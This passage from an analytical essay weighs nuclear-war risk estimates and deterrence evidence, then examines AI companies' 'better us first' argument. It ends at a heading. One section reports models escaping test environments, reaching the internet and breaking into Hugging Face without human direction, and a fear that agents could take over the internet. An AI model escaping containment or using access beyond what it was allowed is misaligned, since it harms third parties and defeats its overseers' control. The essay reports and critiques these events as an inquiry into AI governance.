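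In March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a Londoner would die from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. That autumn, American intelligence reportedly estimated a 50 percent chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew before they were encircled, so nobody can check the estimate.

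Surveys produce a narrower range because they report the median answer. The largest is by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, who questioned 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They also collected earlier surveys:

| Who, and when | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
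| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million killed before 2045 | 5% | about 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | about 0.05% |
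| Sample of the American public, 2024 | The same | 10% | about 0.5% |

The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters were asked about different events, and a single nuclear attack is more likely than one that kills 10 million people. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* thought the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war during the Cold War was similar to their 2022 estimate of 0.35 percent. They considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely way for such a war to start. All these forecasts were made before New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 (Carnegie Corporation).

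### What 80 years of survival can show

Most of these estimates lie between 0.05 and 1 percent a year, and the world's survival since 1945 does little to narrow them. If the risk is r each year, and each year is independent, the chance of getting through 80 years is (1 − r)⁸⁰:

| Risk per year | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

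The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against a steady annual risk of 5 or 10 percent, but it favours a risk of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long is 92 percent at the lower risk and 45 percent at the higher. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1945 should now give the lower risk a probability of 67 percent. Favouring it by ten to one would take about 254 years without nuclear war, counted from 1945. If a thermonuclear war would kill 200 million people, the expected toll is 200,000 deaths a year at the lower risk and 2 million at the higher.

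The risk also varied over time. No two countries could have fought a nuclear war until August 1949, and much of the later danger may have come in a few weeks of crisis. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 30 percent in 1962 and 0.1 percent in each of the other 79 years, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would have been about 65 percent. The fact that no nuclear war occurred therefore does not rule out that the world came very close to one in 1962.

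### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers think survival is even weaker evidence. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone who studies the past will find no such war, however likely it was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that records understate the frequency of any catastrophe that would have left no observers.

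The size of the effect depends on how many people would be left to ask. Let S be the chance of a history without war, and f the population after a war as a fraction of what it would otherwise have been. If we treat ourselves as randomly chosen from the people who could be asking, the chance of finding a peaceful past is

S / (S + (1 − S) × f)

With S at 0.92 and 0.45 for the two levels of risk, survival favours the safer one as follows:

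| Fraction left after a war | Odds in favour of the safer level |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 |
| None | 1 to 1 |

If a war in the mid-1970s had killed 200 million of the world's four billion people, 95 percent would have survived. The shadow therefore makes a significant difference only if war would have come close to ending humanity.

Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that the record needs this correction even then. Suppose 1,000 histories have a yearly risk of war of 1 percent, another 1,000 have a risk of 0.1 percent, and any war kills everyone. After 80 years, about 448 of the more dangerous histories and 923 of the safer ones still have people in them. Anyone alive is then about twice as likely to be in a safer history, so the ordinary calculation was right. The philosopher John Leslie had earlier used the analogy of a prisoner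 who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

The disagreement is over whether our survival is evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low. The critics seem right that it is, because a more dangerous history would have been less likely to leave survivors. Survivorship bias also has little effect on the record of smaller attacks. A single bomb on a Korean battlefield would have left nearly everybody alive to record it, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war in 80 years.

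### Robust safeguards or luck

Brown found the 1979 alarm reassuring because a freak error had put the system under severe stress and the people in it had caught the error before it could spread. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* observes that the Russian military drew the same conclusion from the Norwegian rocket, while most of the world took it as proof of danger. On Brown's reading, the fall from 3,703 conferences to 147, to four and to none is what a good filter produces.

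With luck, a poor system for catching errors could produce the same numbers as a good one for a while. One way to tell them apart is to look at what could still have stopped each error. In 1979 and 1980, satellites and radars provided an independent check, as designed, and an officer would still have had to persuade the president. On B-59, the remaining checks were Arkhipov and a stairway that happened to be blocked.

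Another test is whether errors return after repairs. The errors of March 1980 recurred within months of Brown's assurance. NORAD learned more from the June errors: it stopped sending messages that looked like attack reports and installed a display of what it was transmitting, which it previously could not see. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not set off alerts, which suggests that the repairs helped.

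The most useful evidence would come from false alarms during a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations were calm enough in November 1979 for officers to doubt the warning from the start. Scott Sagan argues that in a tenser week they might have launched the bombers, or worse. At 2.7 serious alarms a year, the chance of one during a 13-day crisis like that of 1962 is about one in ten. NORAD had false warnings during the Cuban crisis, though they stayed almost unknown for years. With complete logs from both countries for the tensest weeks, researchers could check whether officers became quicker to believe such warnings, but most of the Russian logs are still secret.

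The available evidence suggests that the safeguards against an isolated false alarm in peacetime were fairly good by the 1980s. The outcome of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 depended much more on luck.

### Whether another order would have been safer

All these dangers required two countries with nuclear weapons ready to use, so they count against American first possession only if that situation would have been avoided had countries built the bomb in a different order. If the Soviet Union had built it first, both countries would probably still have ended up with missiles on alert for an attack and computerized systems to detect one. The American lead contributed to the Cuban crisis, because Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to make up for having so few that could reach America from Soviet territory. But an American president as far behind in missiles might have taken a similar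 gamble.

If the risk of nuclear war were a steady 1 percent a year, a ten-year delay would have lowered the chance of one by now from 55 percent over 80 years to 51 percent over 70. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have fallen from 7.7 percent to 6.8 percent. The gain would be smaller if most of the danger comes in the early years of a nuclear rivalry, before leaders have learned how a crisis can get out of hand. In that case, the delay would have moved the equivalent of the Cuban crisis from 1962 to about 1972. The gain would be larger if the delay had let the two countries agree on limits before either had missiles that could arrive in half an hour.

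## What the absence of great-power war since 1945 can show

The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other directly during the Cold War. Germany and France, which had fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, have not come close to a fourth. In 1986 John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" and wrote, as International Policy Digest quotes him, that the Cold War had produced the century's longest period of stability among the great powers. Millions of people still died in other wars. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea, which is an exception to the long peace if China was already a great power in 1950.

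Many defenders of deterrence consider the peace between great powers since 1945 the main achievement of nuclear weapons. But Europe's great powers also went 43 years without fighting each other before 1914, when no nuclear weapons existed.

### The argument from deterrence

Gaddis didn't think anyone had planned the peace. Foreign Affairs quotes him as saying that the postwar nations "lucked into" their system of international relations. According to E-International Relations, he thought nuclear weapons helped keep the peace by removing the optimism with which governments used to go to war.

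The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave a fuller argument. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, asked what was new after 1945 and found two things. The world now had two great powers instead of several, and they had nuclear weapons. With only two, each knew who its enemy was and relied mainly on its own forces, so neither had to guess which allies would turn up. His argument about the weapons goes like this:

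1. Governments often start conventional wars because they misjudge their chances and expect defeat, if it comes, to be distant and limited. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win.
2. When both sides have nuclear weapons, the loser can still destroy the winner. The closer an attacker comes to a large gain, the more likely retaliation becomes.
3. Only small gains are therefore safe to pursue, and they are seldom worth a war.
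4. Leaders can see this without careful calculation, because it hardly matters whether they would lose two cities or ten.
5. A country that can deter attack doesn't need extra territory to be secure, which removes an old motive for conquest.

The two changes came at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from the Cold War how much each contributed. The great powers stayed at peace with each other after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which is weak evidence that the weapons helped keep the peace. But the United States was by then so much stronger than any other country that few could have considered fighting it.

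### Peace without the bomb

John Mueller, another political scientist, argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the postwar world would have turned out much the same without nuclear weapons. He gives several reasons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and people who had lived through it did not want another. The two countries capable of starting one had both won the last and were fairly satisfied with the result. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Both governments also believed that a small war between them could easily grow into a large one.

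Stalin had particular reason to respect American industry, which had sent him more than 400,000 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots during the war. If he had overrun Western Europe, he would have made large gains, as Japan did after Pearl Harbor, but would have had no way to stop the United States from arming and coming back. Mueller compares nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and another world war to jumping from the fifth, and argues that the first is more frightening but people who are content with life will not do either.

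The memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second, which is an obvious objection to Mueller's argument. He answers that nearly everyone in Europe except Hitler had learned the lesson of the first war, and that no great power after 1945 had a leader like him. He admits that nuclear weapons might be useful against such a leader, but calls this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". This is a large concession, because one such leader can cause a world war, and preventing that war might be most of the weapons' value.

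Mueller's best evidence is that rich countries almost stopped fighting one another after 1945, including pairs such as Spain and Italy whose peace had little to do with the bomb. He repeated his conclusion in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Foreign Affairs, 2018). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes it harder to believe that developed countries have given up wars of conquest.

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, defends deterrence in *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2015). Critics often cite Argentina's 1982 invasion of the British-held Falkland Islands as a failure of nuclear deterrence. Freedman replies that Britain had not tried to deter Argentina, which expected no military response. Deterrence should be judged by whether other wars would have happened, or grown larger, without the bomb. He also doubts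 that revulsion at war is enough to keep the peace, because governments gave up most of their scruples as the Second World War went on.

### Comparing pairs of countries

Political scientists have tried to settle the matter with statistics. For each pair of countries in each year, they record whether the two fought a war or had a lesser armed dispute, and whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons. They use regression to compare the pairs, allowing for other influences such as distance, alliances and relative strength.

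*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war drop sharply when both countries have nuclear weapons, although the weapons seem to allow more lower-level conflict. When only one country has them, disputes and wars are more likely.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different methods on the same question and found no significant reduction in war between nuclear-armed pairs. The earlier results implied that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight. An estimate that large is a sign that the data contained too few wars to measure the effect. If no nuclear-armed pair in the data has fought, a standard regression can always fit the data slightly better by lowering the estimated chance of war, so the estimate keeps moving toward zero without settling on a value.

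A made-up example shows how little such data can establish. Suppose a pair of hostile states without nuclear weapons has a 1 in 200 chance of going to war in any given year, and the data include 150 yearly observations of hostile pairs with nuclear weapons. If the bomb had no effect, the chance of seeing no war in those observations would still be 47 percent (0.995¹⁵⁰). A single war would make the nuclear-armed pairs look slightly more warlike than the others, since 1 in 150 is more than 1 in 200. The result can therefore depend on whether a researcher counts one borderline conflict as a war.

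Countries with dangerous enemies want the bomb most, which can make nuclear weapons appear to cause conflict. After allowing for some of this, *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) found that in the crises of 1945 to 2000, opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to use violence, but that the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

Bell and Miller also reported that nuclear-armed states were more aggressive, apparently because they expanded their interests after getting the bomb. *Does the bomb really embolden?* reanalyses their data and finds that this effect is not robust to other ways of handling differences between pairs of states. Because there are so few nuclear-armed rivals to study, the regression results depend too much on the choice of method to settle the argument.

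### Whether the peace is unusual

Lewis Fry Richardson, who devised the arms-race equations, thought that wars start at random at a steady average rate, and that their sizes, measured in deaths, follow a power law, in which very large wars are rare but not as rare as one might expect. Clauset (2019) tested this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, using the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. He estimated that of every 100 wars with more than 10,000 battle deaths, about 30 have more than 100,000 and about nine have more than a million.

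Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths:

| Wars beginning in | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He tested whether the last period was unusual using a null model, which assumes that nothing about war changed in 1945. He kept the years in which the 95 wars began, but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, and repeated this many times. In 62 percent of the simulated histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Such a peace is therefore quite ordinary even if the underlying danger never changes.

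He then extended the simulations beyond 2003, assuming that a large war would continue to occur in the real world every 12.8 years. That pattern would have to last until about 100 years after 2003 before 95 percent of the simulated histories had more large wars than the real one. With no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less, but the war in Ukraine, which has killed far more than 26,625 soldiers, has already ruled that out.

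Clauset's test makes it easier to attribute the peace to chance because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years, while people who credit the bomb have a particular date in mind. At the rate of 1823 to 1939, there should have been about ten large wars in the 64 years from 1940. If wars begin at random, the chance of five or fewer is about 5 percent at that rate and about 15 percent at the average rate for the whole period. This is some evidence of a real change, but it is weaker than it looks because people chose the date after the two worst wars on record had just ended.

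The test also covers wars that nuclear deterrence was never supposed to prevent, such as the one between Iran and Iraq. Clauset suggests that more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset a real peace in Europe. His result does not rule out an effect of the bomb on great powers, but chance could easily have produced the peace since 1945, so that peace is not good evidence of such an effect.

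### What preventing a world war would be worth

In Clauset's model, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War occurs about once every 161 years. If nuclear weapons prevented every such war, and each would have killed 50 million people in total, they would save about 310,000 lives a year on average.

An annual chance of about 0.16 percent of a thermonuclear war that killed 200 million people would cancel the benefit of preventing another world war. Most estimates of that chance lie between 0.05 and 1 percent a year. Even if deterrence alone prevented another world war, the expected deaths from the nuclear risk may therefore exceed the lives saved. The comparison is crude because it leaves out smaller wars, which the bomb might prevent or encourage.

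### The stability–instability paradox

If two countries are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a small one. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

The standard example is the Kargil war of 1999. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought for weeks to retake the heights but ordered its aircraft not to cross the line. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw. Pakistan's generals seem to have counted on their new weapons to keep India from widening the war the way it did in 1965. India did keep the war limited, but nuclear weapons had not prevented the war and may have encouraged Pakistan to start it.

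One case cannot show that the bomb caused the fighting, since India and Pakistan had already fought three wars without it. A mathematical model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports the paradox. In it, a conventional war becomes much less likely when either country has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, so a stable nuclear balance makes conventional war more likely.

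In a 2021 article, Goldsmith tested the paradox using synthetic control. For a pair of countries such as India and Pakistan, this method combines other pairs into an artificial one with a similar record before the bomb, then compares the two records afterwards. He examined India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States, and found only limited support for the paradox.

Some of the extra conflict may be indirect. Atwell and Logan (2026) found in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely than other pairs to fight indirectly. They think earlier studies disagreed partly because those studies left out such conflicts.

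Fighting in the 2020s also clearly shows that nuclear weapons do not protect a country from every attack on its territory. In June 2020 at least 24 soldiers died when Chinese and Indian troops fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones instead of guns. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones, going well beyond what either had done at Kargil, and stopped after four days. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024 and held part of it for months.

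Yet Russia and NATO have not gone to war, even though NATO countries have supplied many of the weapons that kill Russian soldiers. Fear of nuclear war has probably restrained both sides. Mueller could answer that NATO's conventional strength would be enough to deter Russia from attacking it. But that explains less well why NATO, with such a large conventional advantage, has kept its own forces out of Ukraine.

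### Whether it mattered who was first

Even if nuclear weapons kept the peace, they might have done so without the United States getting them first. Waltz argues that the owner's character hardly matters. He points out that even Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya became cautious when punishment threatened their hold on power. China is a harder test, because both superpowers considered attacking it to keep Mao from getting the bomb. According to Good Authority, Chinese foreign policy arguably became less disruptive after it got the bomb. Freedman also observes that both totalitarian and democratic governments have shown restraint.

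If they are right, a defender of American first possession needs another premise, about the years when only one country had the bomb: some other country might well have had a monopoly instead, and would have done more harm with it. The benefit of having the United States first is then roughly

q × (H − A)

where q is the chance that another country would otherwise have had the monopoly, H is the harm it would have been expected to do with it, and A is the expected harm of the American monopoly. The peace after 1949 does not appear in the formula, because it would have followed in either case.

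Churchill said in 1950 that only the American bomb protected Europe from an overwhelming attack. If he was right, a Soviet monopoly would have left Europe unprotected, which is a reason to think that H was large. Mueller doubts that Stalin saw Western Europe as worth the risk, or could have taken it quickly.

Waltz agrees that nuclear threats had more effect when only one country could make them, and suggests that a threat from Truman may have helped to get Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946. Mueller replies that any such threat was poorly communicated, and that the Iranian government's own manoeuvres mattered more. Rauchhaus finds that war is more likely when only one side has the bomb, which seems to support worrying about a monopoly. But this finding comes mostly from years when several countries had nuclear weapons, so an attacker had to consider what the others might do. The United States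 did not have to consider this between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb.

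## How AI companies and governments use the same argument

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, both grew out of the "better us first" argument. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world while the researchers earned something like start-up pay. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email. A month later, in a message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which seemed to him the safest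 future. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, started that December.

Altman's emails were private, so they are probably better evidence of his reasoning than a press release would be, though he was also trying to win over a rich backer.

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic, which has since presented itself as the more safety-minded company. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, explains why the company exists. It grants that Anthropic's position is peculiar, since the company is developing what it considers potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier", building the most capable models of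 the time, than leave that work to less careful developers.

Altman was worried about Google when he co-founded OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders later presented their company as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Both times, people who distrusted the leading company started a competitor.

### America ahead of China

Governments and their advisers apply the argument to countries. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work) and that the American government would have to run its own project. He wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead over China, partly so that it could give up some of that lead to work on safety.

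Later that year the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States race to acquire advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge, where the original project had enriched uranium. Gibbons (2026) quotes both statements in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

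Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar case on behalf of democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he calls the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He argues that if every company in the democratic countries stopped developing it, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody could make them stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

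The company and national arguments need different premises:

| | Company argument | National argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who should be ahead | The more careful company | The United States, or democracies together |
| The feared rival | A less careful company, often also American | China or another authoritarian state |
| The main danger | Developers lose control of AI or release it carelessly | A hostile government uses AI to dominate others |
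| What has to be true | The company stays careful under competition, and its example does more good than its speed does harm | The rival would otherwise get there first, and would do more harm with AI |

The national argument does not show that any particular American company should exist. If either Anthropic or OpenAI closed, the other would remain, as would Google. The company argument would be just as strong if China had no AI industry. Because company leaders use both arguments, they can easily slip from one to the other. When they speed up to beat an American competitor, they can tell themselves that they are keeping America ahead.

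The argument also leaves governments more room to slow down than it leaves companies. A government that wants its country to lead could slow all its companies together, provided the country kept some of its lead, but a single company that slows down loses ground to the others.

### Why a careful company would want to lead

The companies' first reason is that safety research needs advanced models. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success lets Anthropic do research on frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that the models of 2023 could hardly deceive, cheat or hack, so studying alignment (how to make AI act as its developers intend) on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria (Amodei, 2026). He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

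Safety research is a good reason to have access to the best models, but a weaker reason to build them first. A company six months behind would still have plenty to study, and outside researchers can test models built by others. The case for building first has to rest on the claim that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, and that whoever builds those models should be looking for them.

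Leading companies also influence what others do. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can put similar pressure on competitors. Anyone can also copy published safety methods. Askell and colleagues add that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

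Amodei's own account is almost the only evidence of how often the recruits' messages change anything. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The remaining reason is that abstaining leaves the work to others. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon lends this some support. d'Ancona (2026) recounts in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* that in the autumn of 2025 the company refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Amodei ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, which put a $200 million deal at risk and showed that Anthropic would give up money for a principle. In February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI soon took over the business.

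Amodei claims that a company like his can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to make that comparison, but the companies' conduct can at least show whether they are as careful as the argument requires.

### Safety policies and withheld models

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and for how much AI is speeding up research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published comparable frameworks. The companies have also sometimes held models back. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full version of its early language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model might find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. That June, the company released a model of the same class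 for general use, with added safeguards.

These delays required some sacrifice from the companies and gave other people time to prepare. But keeping a model from customers only prevents them from misusing it, and does not limit what the model might do while the company itself is running it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped a supposedly offline environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that no employee had directed them and that OpenAI did not know about it for several days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it was the most severe incident of its kind that the company had found, and a research model that OpenAI had never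 released was mainly responsible.

OpenAI also had a warning before the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that by the company's own report, staff saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. This damages the claim to careful custody more than the break-in does, because even a careful developer might be surprised once, but it should stop when it sees the problem.

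OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a detailed account of what went wrong and described steps to improve security, monitoring and alignment. The company published its technical report and linked to an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Without that candour, outsiders might never have learned about the signals in May.

Anthropic had similar incidents that summer. The two companies announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Amodei called the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere less severe than the Hugging Face break-in, but wrote that every frontier company should act as if that break-in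 had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation, between August and October 2026, into whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The investigators reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving them at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

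The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

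Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would want to keep such information from its rivals whether it was worried about safety or only wanted to win.

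The finding also matters for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, concluded that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

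METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The threshold is of little use if Anthropic is slow to notice that its models have passed it. Anthropic did, however, give METR the access it needed to make these criticisms.

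Anthropic's faster progress makes it harder to describe the company as a careful participant that merely keeps up, though faster progress is not misconduct, and METR measured Anthropic's pace rather than its effect on other companies' pace. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, and then released models that did. Amodei's general answer to such complaints is that the company has made many mistakes but has also given up revenue and large parts of its lead for its mission.

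### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing to build AI that could improve itself.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

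Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing on. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received his shares, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

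His testimony, which he gave up money to give, is good evidence of how people inside the companies reason. He said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners, so it is weak evidence that the company had already done so.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but wrote that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

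The companies' argument depends on whether anyone knows how to control superintelligence. If nobody does, a careful company that builds it may do nearly as much harm as a careless one. Its care would then help mainly if it led the company to stop, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress four days after Coxon resigned. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to employees', that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that a slower pace was needed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down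 A.I. Development*, a New York Times report by Isaac (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily limit its speed by waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks it hopelessly small. He optimistically supposes six generations of models, over which the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. The real delay would be even shorter, because the previous model could continue the research in the meantime.

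A larger slowdown raises the national argument again. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But in July, Perrigo reported that many people think open-source models, the best of which are Chinese, are three to six months behind the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. If the American lead is about that long, the United States could not delay by a year or two on its own and stay ahead, unless Chinese developers depend on American advances and so would slow down too. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety.

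Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and so probably requires a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause research first, to gain time and show it is serious, and then negotiate. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, even he would have the United States resume research, as slowly as it could without losing.

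## How far the nuclear precedent carries over to AI

Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. That comparison is hard to learn from because there has been only one nuclear age and scholars still dispute why it went as it did.

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many borrow concepts such as deterrence, or take warnings from failures such as Baruch's plan, rather than copy a nuclear policy. Some also point out that serious people once proposed international ownership of uranium mines, which makes it easier to get equally bold ideas about AI considered. These uses don't require AI to be much like a bomb, and a difference between the two can itself be the lesson. But anyone who argues that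 a careful developer should build superintelligence first, because it went well when the United States built the bomb first, is making a prediction that requires the premises of the nuclear argument to hold for AI as well.

### Whether it is coming anyway, and from whom

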